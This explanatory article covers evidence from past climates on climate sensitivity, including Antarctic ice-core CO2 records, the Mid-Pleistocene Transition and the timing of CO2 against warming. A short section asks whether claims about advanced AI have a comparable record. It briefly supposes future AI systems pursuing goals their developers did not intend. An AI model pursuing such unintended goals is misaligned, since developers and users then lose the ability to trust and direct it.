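# Climate Evidence from Before Human Influence, and Whether Claims about Advanced AI Have a Comparable Record

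## What a climate record from before human influence is, and how it is used

A climate record from before human influence is a natural archive that formed when people had little or no effect on the atmosphere. Antarctic ice holds bubbles of ancient air. Shells in ocean mud, corals and pollen carry traces of past temperature, chemistry and vegetation. Scientists use these archives to work out how warm or cold the Earth once was and why, which lets them estimate how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

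The usual measure of that response is climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In 1979 a study group convened by the US National Research Council estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Several decades of further assessments did not narrow the range (Cooper and Armour, 2024, *Ice-age analysis suggests worst-case global warming is less likely*). Evidence from past climates is a large part of why the range has since begun to shrink.

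### Forcing, feedback and sensitivity

Radiative forcing is a change imposed on the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). Doubling carbon dioxide imposes about 4 W/m², and the planet then warms until it sends the extra energy back to space. The 4 W/m² figure is the central estimate in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, which Sherwood, Webb and colleagues wrote in 2020 for the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), an international research body.

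How much warming that takes depends on feedbacks: responses to warming or cooling that strengthen or weaken it. When sea ice melts, dark water takes its place and absorbs more sunlight, which adds to the warming. A warmer planet also radiates more heat to space, which limits it. Sherwood and colleagues add all the feedbacks into one number, λ, the change in the planet's net energy intake per degree of warming. For a stable climate λ is negative. Once the climate has settled, the temperature change equals −(forcing)/λ. That holds for any forcing, including the one from doubled carbon dioxide, so dividing one case by the other makes λ cancel:

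climate sensitivity = (forcing from doubled carbon dioxide) × (temperature change) / (total forcing)

In an invented example, a past climate stayed 3 °C colder than the pre-industrial one for thousands of years. The total forcing was −6 W/m², half from lower carbon dioxide and half from ice sheets that reflected sunlight. The sensitivity is then 4 × (−3) / (−6) = 2 °C. Someone who forgot the ice sheets would divide by −3 instead and get 4 °C.

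Over thousands of years, ice sheets are a feedback, since they grow because the world is cold. But Sherwood and colleagues want the sensitivity that applies to the next century or two, too short a time for ice sheets to change much, so they count ice sheets as a forcing. They formally define sensitivity by extrapolating from the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide to the point where the energy budget balances. In the few climate models that researchers have run for long enough to check, the full equilibrium warming from one doubling is about 6 per cent higher on average than this measure, which is close enough for most purposes.

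### Why the thermometer record does not settle it

The thermometer record is the obvious place to apply the equation, but it is short. Permanent observing networks with near-global reach began only around 1850, and satellites have observed clouds for only a few decades. Still, the temperature term is fairly well known. Sherwood and colleagues estimate the warming between 1861–1880 and 2006–2018 at 1.03 ± 0.14 °C. Most of the uncertainty is in the denominator.

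Part of it comes from the ocean, which has not finished warming. In 2006–2018 the Earth took in about 0.8 W/m² more than it sent out, and over 95 per cent of that surplus went into the sea. The forcing so far has therefore not yet produced all of its warming, and anyone using the equation must subtract the growth in this imbalance, about 0.6 W/m², from the total forcing. Estimates of the imbalance before about 1950 come entirely from models.

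Aerosols are a larger source of uncertainty. These fine particles, many of them from burning fuel, reflect sunlight and alter clouds, which offsets some of the greenhouse warming. Sherwood and colleagues use an estimate of aerosol forcing that runs from −3.15 to −0.37 W/m². Mostly for that reason, their range for the total forcing runs from about zero to 2.71 W/m², with a middle value of 1.83. The middle value gives a sensitivity of 4 × 1.03 / (1.83 − 0.6), or about 3.3 °C. Total forcings of 2.4 and 1.2 W/m², both well inside the range, would give 2.3 °C and nearly 7 °C respectively.

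If every sensitivity between 0 and 20 °C is assumed equally likely, Sherwood and colleagues find that the historical record narrows the range to between 2.0 and 16.1 °C. They then allow for the pattern effect, the way the location of warming affects the strength of feedbacks. Recent warming has happened in places that favour reflective low cloud, so it probably understates future warming. With that correction, the range becomes 2.8 to 18.6 °C, though the upper limit mostly reflects the starting assumption.

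A long-lasting past climate avoids some of the problems of estimating carbon dioxide's warming effect from the modern record. The ocean had time to adjust, there was no industrial haze from burning coal, and the temperature change was often several degrees instead of one. Carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever released it, so these conditions help the estimate, not the absence of people itself. Past climates also have their own unknowns, such as how much dust was in the air.

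### Three lines of evidence

Sherwood and colleagues combine three lines of evidence. One is the study of feedback processes, in which researchers use modern observations and detailed models of clouds, water vapour and ice to estimate λ from its parts. The others are historical warming and the record of past climates. The lines can be consistent without giving the same range. If one put sensitivity above 3 °C and another put it between 0 and 4 °C, together they would put it between 3 and 4 °C.

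Their firmest result is that a sensitivity below 2 °C is hard to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence. The historical line, though weak evidence against high values, is fairly strong evidence against low ones. The planet has already warmed by about a degree under a forcing almost certainly smaller than that of doubled carbon dioxide, and more warming is on its way. A sensitivity below 2 °C would require aerosol cooling near zero, or weak aerosol cooling together with a smaller pattern effect than expected. The best evidence against values above 4.5 °C comes from past climates, chiefly the last ice age.

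Together, the three lines of evidence gave a 66 per cent range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C for climate sensitivity. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024) revised the ice-age part in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* and got a best estimate of 2.9 °C, with a 66 per cent range of 2.4 to 3.5 °C. Combining the lines to narrow the range depends on their being largely independent, and they are not entirely independent. Researchers use climate models to help interpret all three, and Sherwood and colleagues acknowledge that an error in the models could bias every line in the same direction.

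### Where human influence begins

Climate scientists usually measure forcing relative to 1750, shortly before the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. For temperature, they use the average of 1850–1900 as the baseline, because good enough measurements begin then. Chen, Rojas and colleagues, in *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of the 2021 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), estimate that the world warmed by about 0.1 °C between the two baselines, though the uncertainty range includes a slight cooling. Carbon dioxide rose from about 278 to 285 parts per million (ppm) between 1750 and 1850, an increase that takes around three years at present rates. Fossil fuels account for little of that early rise, which Chen and colleagues attribute mostly to changes in land use.

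*The Anthropogenic Greenhouse Era Began Thousands of Years Ago* (Ruddiman, 2003) proposed that people were raising carbon dioxide by clearing land long before 1800. In each of the three previous warm intervals between ice ages, carbon dioxide peaked early and then fell for more than 10,000 years. In the present interval it also began to fall, but about 8,000 years ago it started rising and reached 280–285 ppm. On the earlier pattern it should have dropped to 240–245 ppm, so Ruddiman estimated that forest clearance had added about 40 ppm. Methane began rising about 5,000 years ago, which he linked to flooded rice fields. He estimated that the two gases together had warmed the world by about 0.8 °C before industry began.

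The IPCC does not accept this. Plants and soils contain relatively little of the heavier isotope carbon-13, so carbon from felled forests should lower the share of carbon-13 in the carbon dioxide trapped in ice cores. The measured isotopes do not support an early human influence. They fit natural vegetation loss combined with changes in ocean chemistry, though the IPCC has low confidence in how much each contributed. For methane, isotopes point to natural sources in the southern tropics.

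Ruddiman's side still defends its view. Eos' *Early Agriculture Has Kept Earth Warm for Millennia* reports a comparison with one closely similar earlier warm interval. Carbon dioxide had fallen by 17 ppm towards the end of that interval, but it rose by 20 ppm in ours. A defence on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, cites pollen from European lakes that shows forest shrinking from about 6,000 years ago. The two camps give similar figures for how much carbon early farmers released. Ruddiman's explanation needed about 320 billion tonnes, and one IPCC estimate for the time before 1750 is 328 billion, with a very wide margin of error. Much of the dispute is over how much of that carbon stayed in the air. Over thousands of years, the ocean and regrowing plants can absorb most of such a slow release.

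Even if Ruddiman is right and the "pre-industrial" baseline is partly man-made, the record from before 8,000 years ago is still free of human influence.

The main cases all predate human influence on the climate. The Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, 56 million years ago, was a warming of about 5 °C that followed a large natural release of carbon. Glacial cycles, the swings between ice ages and warm intervals, have each lasted about 100,000 years in the recent past, and Antarctic ice preserves air from the last 800,000 years. The Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age, was about 21,000 years ago. Carbon dioxide began to rise about 18,000 years ago as the ice age ended, and the present warm interval, the Holocene, began 11,700 years ago.

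### Four questions to ask of a past record

*Is it the same system, or at least the same kind of thing?* The ice-age Earth was the same planet under the same physics, but its feedbacks may have had a different strength because it was colder, a possibility climate scientists call state dependence. The Earth differs more from today's the further back one goes, and eventually even the continents are in different places. Sherwood and colleagues account for these differences by adding a correction to λ, with an error range, for each past climate they use. Most arguments from analogy don't quantify the differences between the things they compare.

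In the ice-age case, cause and effect were recorded separately. The carbon dioxide record comes from trapped air and much of the temperature evidence from the chemistry of marine fossils, so the two might not have matched. In the historical record, cause and effect are not separate when aerosol forcing is estimated by finding the value that best reproduces the observed warming. That calculation already depends on a value for climate sensitivity, so using the result to estimate sensitivity would be circular. Sherwood and colleagues avoid such estimates for that reason. Separate records also have to be matched in time. Dating errors are a century or two at best for the past 40,000 years, and 1,000 to 2,000 years by half a million years ago.

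Reading the record always takes some present-day knowledge. Laboratories can measure carbon dioxide in an ice bubble directly, but most past temperatures come from proxies, measurable traces such as shell chemistry that researchers calibrate largely on modern samples. Researchers cannot observe forcings and have to calculate them. The record is still useful, but a past case gives less independent support to a theory if researchers needed that theory to interpret the case.

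The strength of a record depends partly on how many instances it contains and whether an observer could have seen the opposite outcome. Ruddiman's argument that the fourth warm interval is unnatural rests on three earlier ones, which is a small sample. But if the climate had barely responded to carbon dioxide, people would still have been around to drill the ice and find that out. Some other records lack this property. Anyone who asks whether intelligence tends to evolve lives on a planet where it did, and would even if it almost never does. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them.

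### Why a claim about advanced AI might want one

Many claims about advanced AI concern systems more capable than any yet built. One is that such systems will be prone to misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. The direct evidence on this claim is roughly like the thermometer record, in that it covers a short time and does not yet include the conditions of most interest. Much of it also comes from designed tests, so a sceptic can answer that the designers found what they had set up. The Antarctic ice that records past carbon dioxide levels formed naturally, so it avoids this objection. An earlier natural instance, meaning a past occurrence of the process in question that nobody designed as a test and that left readable traces, would also be harder to dismiss in this way.

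There is also a statistical reason. Sherwood and colleagues point out that evidence modifies a starting probability, and when the evidence is weak, the result depends heavily on where you started. For advanced AI, the starting probability often comes from a reference class, a set of past events treated as similar enough to the future one, and the choice of class can largely decide the answer. Proposed classes include the evolution of human intelligence, the gap between what natural selection favoured and what humans want, the species that humans displaced, and the search for technological civilisations older than ours.

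## Carbon dioxide in Antarctic ice across the glacial cycles

Antarctic ice contains old air and evidence of local temperature. The longest unbroken record published in full covers 800,000 years, so researchers can follow carbon dioxide and temperature through eight glacial cycles. Measurements published in 2026 on much older fragments of ice fit the expected pattern less well.

### From snow to a carbon dioxide measurement

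Almost no snow melts on the high Antarctic plateau, so each year's snow buries the last. The weight turns older snow into firn, a porous material between snow and ice that air can still move through. At a depth of roughly 50 to 100 metres, the pores close into bubbles, which keep the air they held at that moment.

The air is therefore younger than the ice around it, by up to a few thousand years at the driest sites. This gap has little effect on the measured level of carbon dioxide, but makes it harder to tell whether carbon dioxide led or followed warming. Pores also close at slightly different times, so one sample blends air from decades or even centuries, and a brief spike in carbon dioxide would appear lower and longer than it was.

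Laboratories usually free the air by crushing the ice in a vacuum, well below freezing. They avoid melting it because dust and acids in the meltwater can react and produce extra carbon dioxide. The best measurements are good to about 2 parts per million (ppm). Krauss, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *The first coarse-resolution Beyond EPICA CO2 record covering the Mid-Pleistocene Transition*, describe a newer method that needs only 10 to 15 grams of ice. A laser turns the ice straight into vapour, and a spectrometer measures carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and the carbon isotopes in the one or two millilitres of air released. Using less ice matters most near the bottom of a core, where the weight of the ice above has squeezed thousands of years into each metre.

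The temperature evidence comes from the ice itself. A small share of water molecules contain oxygen-18 or deuterium, heavier forms of oxygen and hydrogen, and these molecules condense more readily than ordinary ones. Moist air therefore loses them in rain and snow as it cools on its way to Antarctica, and the colder it gets, the fewer remain in the snow that falls there. Researchers convert the ratio of heavy to ordinary molecules into degrees, largely by comparing the ratio in snow with the temperature at present-day sites. This gives the temperature where the snow fell. Polar temperatures vary more than the global average, so a global estimate requires a further scaling step.

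### How the orbit paces the ice ages

Three slow changes in the Earth's motion alter where and when sunlight arrives. The tilt of the axis varies over about 41,000 years. The season in which the Earth passes closest to the Sun shifts over roughly 20,000 years, and the orbit becomes more and less elongated over about 100,000. Milutin Milankovitch, a Serbian scientist, argued in the early twentieth century that northern summers determine whether ice sheets grow. When they are cool, some of the winter's snow survives, and over thousands of years it can build up into an ice sheet. Hays, Imbrie and Shackleton tested the idea on ocean sediments in 1976, and RealClimate's *The Puzzling Pleistocene* (2026) credits their work with demonstrating the skill of Milankovitch's model.

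Changes in Earth's orbit explain the timing of the ice ages much better than their size. Summer sunlight in the far north can change by tens of watts per square metre, but most of that is a shift between seasons and latitudes. Averaged over the globe and the year, the change is well under 1 W/m². An ice age cooled the planet by several degrees, so something must have amplified the orbital signal. Growing ice sheets reflected more sunlight, and the ocean took up carbon dioxide from the air. Both cooled the planet further.

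In the glacial cycles, carbon dioxide acted as a feedback on climate changes that variations in Earth's orbit started. The sensitivity equation still treats carbon dioxide as a forcing, because it relates temperature change to a given change in the gas.

The length of the cycles is also hard to explain. The 100,000-year change in the shape of Earth's orbit has only a weak direct effect on sunlight, yet ice ages have come at about that interval for most of the last million years. RealClimate lists the strength of the 100,000-year ice-age cycle among the unsolved problems. Earlier ice ages came roughly every 41,000 years, matching the cycle in the tilt of Earth's axis. Krauss and colleagues place the change, called the Mid-Pleistocene Transition, between 1.25 million and 800,000 years ago. The orbital variations stayed much the same throughout, so the explanation has to lie in the climate system.

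### The 800,000-year record

*High-resolution carbon dioxide concentration record 650,000-800,000 years before present* (Luthi, Bereiter, Blunier and colleagues, 2008) completed the record with measurements from the lowest 200 metres of the core from Dome C, a site on the East Antarctic plateau. These added two glacial cycles to the six already known. Over the whole 800,000 years, carbon dioxide stayed between 172 and 300 ppm. It remained below 180 ppm for 3,000 years in one ice age, and it was lower than in later cycles for much of the period between 750,000 and 650,000 years ago.

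Luthi and colleagues found a strong correlation between carbon dioxide and Antarctic temperature through all eight cycles. The correlation alone does not show which causes the other, and here each affects the other. Cold water dissolves more carbon dioxide than warm water, so cooling lowers the amount in the air, which causes more cooling.

But physicists can calculate carbon dioxide's warming effect without the correlation. Equal proportional changes in carbon dioxide have roughly equal effects, and a doubling adds about 4 W/m². A fall from 280 to 180 ppm therefore has an effect of about −2.5 W/m², several times the size of the orbit's effect on the global yearly average. The ice record supplies the size of the fall, which nobody could have calculated from the physics of the gas.

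Carbon dioxide now stands above 420 ppm, at least 40 per cent higher than the highest value in the 800,000-year record. The recent rise is also very fast. *Abrupt CO2 release to the atmosphere under glacial and early interglacial climate conditions* (Nehrbass-Ahles, Shin and colleagues, 2020) examines the period from 450,000 to 330,000 years ago in unusual detail and reports bursts of carbon dioxide lasting about a century. Some occurred in warm intervals, which surprised the researchers. The bursts coincided with disruptions of the Atlantic's circulation, apparently caused by melting ice, but the researchers could not explain why this happened in warm intervals.

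The largest natural jump added about 15 ppm. According to Lab Manager's *Anthropogenic CO2 Increase Is Unprecedented*, a reprinted University of Bern press release, people were adding that much every six years. The release also describes the natural jumps as almost ten times slower than the modern rise, and the two figures agree if the largest jump took about 60 years. Because firn blends air of different ages, the real jumps may have been somewhat sharper than they look in the ice. But blending could hardly hide a rise like the modern one, because the extra carbon dioxide would have stayed in the air for many centuries and shown up in many successive samples.

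### Sensitivity from eight glacial cycles

A record this long varies enough to estimate climate sensitivity without relying on a single ice age. Friedrich, Timmermann and colleagues (2016) made such an estimate for the last 784,000 years in *Nonlinear climate sensitivity and its implications for future greenhouse warming*. This required histories of global temperature and forcing.

For temperature, they began with 14 ocean-sediment records of sea-surface temperature. These sites do not represent the whole globe, and the sea surface warms and cools less than the air over land and ice. So they compared the cooling at those sites with global cooling in eight climate models' simulations of the Last Glacial Maximum. Global cooling in the simulations was 1.95 times as large on average, so they multiplied the sediment record by 1.95.

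Friedrich and colleagues also ran a simpler climate model through the entire period. Its temperature swings were too small, so they enlarged them to match 63 sediment records from the most recent cycle. They then averaged the two temperature histories, which had a correlation of 0.79 and gave warmings of about 5.0 and 6.5 °C since the Last Glacial Maximum. The paper slightly overstates the case in calling the two reconstructions independent, because the team used models to scale the sediment record and sediment records to scale the model run.

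The forcing history combined greenhouse gases, dust and the sunlight that ice sheets reflected. At the coldest times, the total forcing reached about −6.5 W/m². An ice-age cooling midway between the two reconstructions, about 5.75 °C, would give a sensitivity of 4 × (−5.75) / (−6.5), or 3.5 °C. Friedrich and colleagues made a more careful estimate by fitting a straight line to temperature against forcing for the whole 784,000 years. Its slope gave 3.22 °C per doubling.

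A curve fit the points better than a straight line. Each extra W/m² corresponded to 0.48 °C of warming in the coldest phases, equivalent to a sensitivity of 1.78 °C, and to 1.32 °C in the warmest phases, equivalent to 4.88 °C. Friedrich and colleagues consider the warm-phase value the right one for the future. They applied it to a scenario with very high emissions, allowing for the time the ocean takes to warm, and projected 5.9 °C of warming by 2100. The climate models they used for comparison averaged 4.9 °C.

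The overall average deserves more confidence than the warm value. It uses the full swing between ice age and warm interval, which is large compared with the errors, and it falls within the range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C that Sherwood and colleagues later reached from all their evidence. The warm value depends on a narrow part of the record where the forcing changed little, so small errors in temperature or forcing change the slope considerably. When Friedrich and colleagues assumed an ice-age cooling of only 3 °C, the lowest published estimate they tested, the warm value fell to 2.52 °C. Dust is another weakness, because they used a forcing of 1.9 W/m² when published values ran from about 0.3 to more than 3.

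No interval in these eight cycles was much warmer than today, so Friedrich and colleagues declined to project beyond this century. Older records, such as that of the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, can provide more direct evidence on whether sensitivity rises in warmer climates.

### Three million years of ice from the Allan Hills

The 800,000-year record begins after the end of the Mid-Pleistocene Transition and long after the northern ice ages started, about 2.7 million years ago. Many researchers suspected that a slow fall in carbon dioxide had caused both changes, but they had no direct measurements of the air from those times.

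Some of that air survives in the Allan Hills, a blue ice area on the edge of the East Antarctic ice sheet. Wind strips away the snow there, and the movement of the ice sheet can bring very old ice close to the surface. The layers are folded, broken and sometimes upside down, so researchers can't date the ice by counting down from the present. Instead, they date each sample separately by its argon, as Brook (2026) explains in *Pleistocene to late Miocene ice core records of climate and atmospheric composition*. Radioactive potassium in rocks slowly turns into argon-40, which leaks into the atmosphere, so older air contains less of it. Researchers have now dated more than 300 samples, the oldest of which is 6.7 million years old. Eos reports that scientists compare a continuous core to a video and these samples to scattered snapshots.

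Two papers in *Nature* in March 2026 used this ice to cover the last 3 million years. *Broadly stable atmospheric CO2 and CH4 levels over the past 3 million years*, by Marks-Peterson and colleagues, reports greenhouse gas measurements, with average carbon dioxide near 250 ppm in the early part of the record. According to the journal's press summary, Nature Asia's *Climate science* (2026), carbon dioxide fell by only about 20 ppm between 2.9 and 1.2 million years ago, then stayed stable until 800,000 years ago. Methane did not change significantly.

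In *Global ocean heat content over the past 3 million years*, Shackleton and colleagues estimated the average temperature of the whole ocean. Their method, which Shackleton describes more fully in *Tracking Past Changes in Ocean Heat Content with Atmospheric Noble Gases*, relies on the ocean and atmosphere together holding a nearly fixed amount of xenon and krypton. Cold water dissolves more of both gases, but the effect is stronger for xenon, so the ratio of xenon to krypton in the air drops when the ocean cools. Because the atmosphere is well mixed, the air bubbles in a single ice sample can give an average for the entire ocean.

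That average fell by 2 to 2.5 °C over the 3 million years, with a marked cooling around 2.7 million years ago. *Mean global ocean temperatures during the last glacial transition* (Bereiter, Shackleton and colleagues, 2018) used the same gases to show that the ocean warmed by 2.57 °C at the end of the last ice age, when carbon dioxide rose by about 80 ppm. So the long cooling was nearly as large as that warming, but carbon dioxide changed by only about a quarter as much.

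The carbon dioxide values from the oldest samples are the least certain. An earlier draft of the greenhouse gas paper, *Ice cores from the Allan Hills, Antarctica show relatively stable atmospheric CO2*, gave the fall as 25 ppm. It also reported that decaying organic matter had added carbon dioxide to samples between 2.8 and 3.1 million years old. The team used carbon isotopes to subtract this contamination and found levels below 300 ppm. Those levels conflict with marine evidence for the preceding warm epoch, the Pliocene. A University of Bristol release on one such study put carbon dioxide at 350–400 ppm, when the Earth was about 2 °C warmer than today. But cleaner Allan Hills ice also gives values below 300 ppm as far back as 2.7 million years, so the low levels do not come only from the correction.

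### Possible explanations for the cooling

RealClimate estimates that a 20 to 30 ppm fall in carbon dioxide would reduce radiative forcing by about 0.45 to 0.7 W/m² and cool the surface by around 1 °C. The ocean cooled by at least 2 °C, and according to RealClimate the surface probably cooled by more. Even the 1 °C estimate seems high, because with a climate sensitivity of 3 °C the standard equation gives 0.3 to 0.5 °C, and slow feedbacks such as spreading ice would have to supply the rest.

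The measurements may be wrong. The techniques are new, and Raymond Pierrehumbert, a planetary physicist at Oxford, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to two papers on links between ancient climate shifts* that there is "always room for surprise" with them. He also called the team careful and very talented.

The climate might instead have been unusually sensitive to small changes. Carrie Lear, a climate scientist at Cardiff University, argues for a version of this view in the same collection, in which a small change can carry ice sheets across a threshold and shift the whole system. If the fall in carbon dioxide were the only forcing, and the surface cooled by just 2 °C, the equation would give a sensitivity of 11 to 18 °C, far higher than anything in the later glacial cycles. A threshold in the ice sheets is more plausible because the growing ice would supply much of the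 forcing, but there would still need to be evidence that it supplied enough.

RealClimate also tentatively suggests volcanic activity or dust. Richard Allan, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, points out that North and South America had only recently joined, so winds, vegetation and ocean currents differed from today's.

Eric Wolff, an ice-core scientist at Cambridge, wrote the commentary that *Nature* published with the two papers. According to RealClimate, he seems to think the ocean was driving the change, which RealClimate says "might be backwards". That objection is somewhat persuasive, because a cooling planet would cool its ocean whatever the cause. Pierrehumbert similarly says that ocean heat is itself a measure of climate change, and that the two papers do not claim it caused anything. For the ocean to drive global cooling, a change in its currents would have to alter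 how much sunlight the Earth reflected or how much heat it lost to space. More sea ice could do that, for example, but we cannot tell from the noble gases whether it happened.

They do hint that heat moved within the ocean. Across the Mid-Pleistocene Transition, the surface cooled while the whole ocean's average temperature stayed steady. Clark, Shakun and colleagues (2025), in *Mean ocean temperature change and decomposition of the benthic δ18O record*, found the same divergence using other evidence. Before the transition, the whole ocean's departure from its pre-industrial temperature was only about half the surface's, but by the end the two were about equal. Clark and colleagues propose that a colder, icier Southern Ocean began to mix more deeply and carried more surface heat downwards. Their account starts with long-term surface cooling and does not explain what caused it.

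### Averages, minima and the Beyond EPICA core

In Allan Hills ice more than a million years old, mixing and thinning have blurred warm intervals and ice ages together, so the carbon dioxide measurements are long-term averages. This is a serious limitation for studying the Mid-Pleistocene Transition, because an ice sheet in a warm summer 900,000 years ago responded to the carbon dioxide level at that time, and the average over several cycles might barely change even if the ice-age minimum dropped.

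Ocean sediments suggest that the minimum did drop. Shells of tiny marine organisms contain boron, whose isotope ratios vary with the acidity of the water, which depends on carbon dioxide. *Atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration across the mid-pleistocene transition* (2009) estimated from such shells that ice-age levels were about 31 microatmospheres higher before the transition than after it (a microatmosphere is close to 1 ppm), while warm-interval levels were similar. *Causes of ice age intensification across the Mid-Pleistocene Transition* estimated the difference between ice-age and warm-interval levels at 43 microatmospheres before the transition and 75 after, and attributed the increase mainly to lower ice-age levels.

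Nuber and colleagues make the strongest case that carbon dioxide caused the transition, in *Mid Pleistocene Transition caused by decline in atmospheric CO2*, a 2025 preprint. They used boron from three sediment cores, in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, and found that carbon dioxide minima became lower and lasted longer between 1.3 million and 600,000 years ago. In their ice-sheet model, the lower levels let North America's two great ice sheets merge and survive periods of strong summer sunlight, so an ice age that would have ended after 40,000 years continued.

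The team has since checked its indirect evidence against the ice cores. *Continuous CO2 reconstruction across the MPT from boron isotopes* (Rae, Nuber and colleagues, 2026) reports excellent agreement where the two records overlap. It also describes times when an expected warm period did not arrive and carbon dioxide rose only a little, although Earth's orbit should have pushed it higher. The team infers that the size of the ice sheets helped keep carbon in the Southern Ocean. If so, low carbon dioxide was partly a result of large ice sheets as well as a cause of them, which makes the causal claim in the preprint's title hard to test.

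Fischer, Krauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *The first millennial-resolution triple greenhouse gas record over the MPT* that carbon dioxide changes below about 20 ppm are hard to resolve with boron. The changes in dispute are not much larger than that. A continuous ice core would be better evidence, and the European project Beyond EPICA now has one. It drilled about 2.8 kilometres down at Little Dome C in Antarctica, where the layers are in chronological order. The team presented its first greenhouse gas results at a conference in Vienna in May 2026.

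The results are preliminary. Fischer and colleagues report minimal long-term change in carbon dioxide across the transition, in line with the Allan Hills record, but also substantial swings between ice ages and warm intervals that the blue ice had smoothed out. ERR Novaator's *Iidne puursüdamik heitis valgust CO2 ja jääaegade ringmängule*, an Estonian account based on a report in *Science*, reports that carbon dioxide rose by 50 ppm in a few thousand years about 950,000 years ago, then dropped to 170 ppm, just below the previous record low. That low coincided with the first ice age of the 100,000-year cycle. It also puts the fall in average carbon dioxide over the whole transition at 20–25 ppm.

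These findings are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. If ice-age levels fell by about 30 ppm and warm-interval levels did not change, the average would fall by perhaps 15 ppm, or somewhat more as the ice ages lengthened, which is hard to detect in scattered samples. Lower minima may still have helped to lengthen the ice ages. The single deep minimum about 950,000 years ago is suggestive, but the Beyond EPICA team does not yet know whether it was an isolated event.

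The new core also bears on the main rival theory, which holds that early ice sheets slid easily over soft soil and loose rock, called regolith, until they had scraped it away. In this theory, later ice sheets slid less easily over the exposed bedrock, grew thicker and melted less readily. Wolff had suggested the ice-sheet bed as a possible cause in a commentary on earlier Allan Hills measurements. Newly exposed granite gives off a trace gas, carbon tetrafluoride, as it weathers, so an abrupt loss of regolith should have raised the gas's level in the air. ERR Novaator reports that the Bern group found no such rise. This counts against a sudden loss around 950,000 years ago, and less clearly against a gradual one.

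### Does the puzzle weaken the case that carbon dioxide warms the planet?

Steven Koonin, a former US energy official now at the Hoover Institution, told GB News that the results "show CO2 is not the control knob of the climate" (*Greenhouse gases NOT to blame for prehistoric climate change*).

The measurements support part of this. Carbon dioxide was probably not the main cause of the cooling that began the northern ice ages, as Allan also says. But a cooling with another cause is not evidence that carbon dioxide has a weak effect. Evidence for that would be a large change in carbon dioxide that left the temperature nearly unchanged, with no other forcing to cancel its effect. The Allan Hills record instead shows a large change in temperature with a small change in carbon dioxide. In the glacial cycles of the last 800,000 years, both changes were large, and they occurred together every time.

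The case for warming rests on carbon dioxide's absorption of heat, which laboratories can measure, and has never depended on the start of the ice ages. Estimates of how strongly carbon dioxide warms the climate come from other periods, including the Last Glacial Maximum, and the new papers do not change the evidence from that period.

They do complicate estimates of sensitivity from the cooling 2.7 million years ago, because the equation works only if the total forcing includes everything important, and something important is evidently missing. Similarly, if carbon dioxide in the warm Pliocene really was below 300 ppm, then either the climate responded more strongly than most estimates allow or some other factor kept the planet warm. Pierrehumbert does not find this reassuring, because the climate went through an enormous transition that nobody can yet explain, and people are now changing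 carbon dioxide far more than it changed then.

The Beyond EPICA core should eventually give the minimum carbon dioxide level of every ice age across the Mid-Pleistocene Transition. But according to Eos, modelling suggests that Antarctica has no continuous ice older than about 1.5 million years. Researchers will therefore have to keep using shells and fragments of older ice to study the start of the northern ice ages.

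## Whether carbon dioxide led or followed warming at the end of the last ice age

As the last ice age ended, between about 19,000 and 11,000 years ago, Antarctica warmed by around 10 °C and carbon dioxide rose by about 80 ppm. In several ice cores, temperature appeared to rise roughly 800 years before carbon dioxide. People who doubt that carbon dioxide causes much warming often cite this lag. Skeptical Science's *CO2 lags temperature*, which rebuts their argument, quotes Joe Barton, a Texas congressman until 2019. He cited a lag of 200 to 1,000 years and reasoned that the rise in carbon dioxide could not have caused warming that came before it.

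If Antarctica began warming a few centuries before carbon dioxide rose, something else started the warming there. But the warming lasted several thousand years, and carbon dioxide was rising for most of that time, so it could still have caused much of the rest. To find out whether it did, researchers need temperatures from other parts of the world and a calculation of how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet. They also need a better figure for the lag, because the earlier estimate of 800 years was probably too long.

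### Matching the air to the ice

Air becomes sealed in ice 50 to 120 metres below the surface, so it is younger than the ice around it. Researchers have to correct for this age difference before they can compare carbon dioxide with temperature.

At Vostok and Dome C, two sites on the dry East Antarctic plateau, the difference is now 2,400 to 3,300 years. Pedro, Rasmussen and van Ommen (2012) report in *Tightened constraints on the time-lag between Antarctic temperature and CO2* that it was 4,500 to 5,200 years during the coldest part of the last ice age. So the correction is several times larger than the lag researchers are trying to measure.

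Suppose the ice shows that warming began 18,000 years ago, and the first rise in carbon dioxide appears in air bubbles in 22,500-year-old ice. If the air is 4,000 years younger than that ice, carbon dioxide rose 500 years before the temperature. If it is 4,500 years younger, the two rose together, and if it is 5,000 years younger, carbon dioxide rose 500 years after the temperature. An error of about a tenth in the estimated age difference between the air and the ice can therefore reverse the apparent order of events.

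Early studies calculated the age difference with models of how snow compacts. One of them, a 2001 study of the Dome C core, put the lag at the start of the last warming at 800 ± 600 years. Chowdhry Beeman, Gest and colleagues (2019) explain in *Antarctic temperature and CO2* that later work found the compaction model was wrong by several centuries for dry sites in glacial times. The model underestimated the age of the air, and so dated the rise in carbon dioxide too late.

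### Estimates of the lag

The more precise figure of 800 ± 200 years comes from an earlier thaw, about 240,000 years ago. In a 2003 paper, *Timing of Atmospheric CO2 and Antarctic Temperature Changes Across Termination III*, Caillon, Severinghaus and colleagues avoided the age difference by taking both records from the air bubbles in the Vostok core. They noticed that the argon isotopes in the bubbles closely followed the temperature record in the ice, so they used argon as a stand-in for temperature. Shifting the carbon dioxide record by 800 years gave the best match with the argon.

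Caillon and colleagues called this result tentative because they did not know why argon followed temperature. Parrenin (2013), in *Synchronous Change of Atmospheric CO2 and Antarctic Temperature*, later suggested that dust might have affected how the snow compacted, and therefore the argon. Dust levels changed before temperature did in that thaw, so the argon may have changed early too, making the lag look longer than it was.

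Pedro and colleagues reduced the age gap between the air and the ice by choosing sites with more snowfall. At Siple Dome and Byrd, in West Antarctica, the air was only 500 to 800 years younger than the ice, even during the coldest period. For temperature, they averaged five cores from nearer the coast, because a single core also records local effects such as changes in the height of the ice sheet. They put all the records on one timescale by matching changes in methane, which appear almost simultaneously in Greenland and Antarctic ice.

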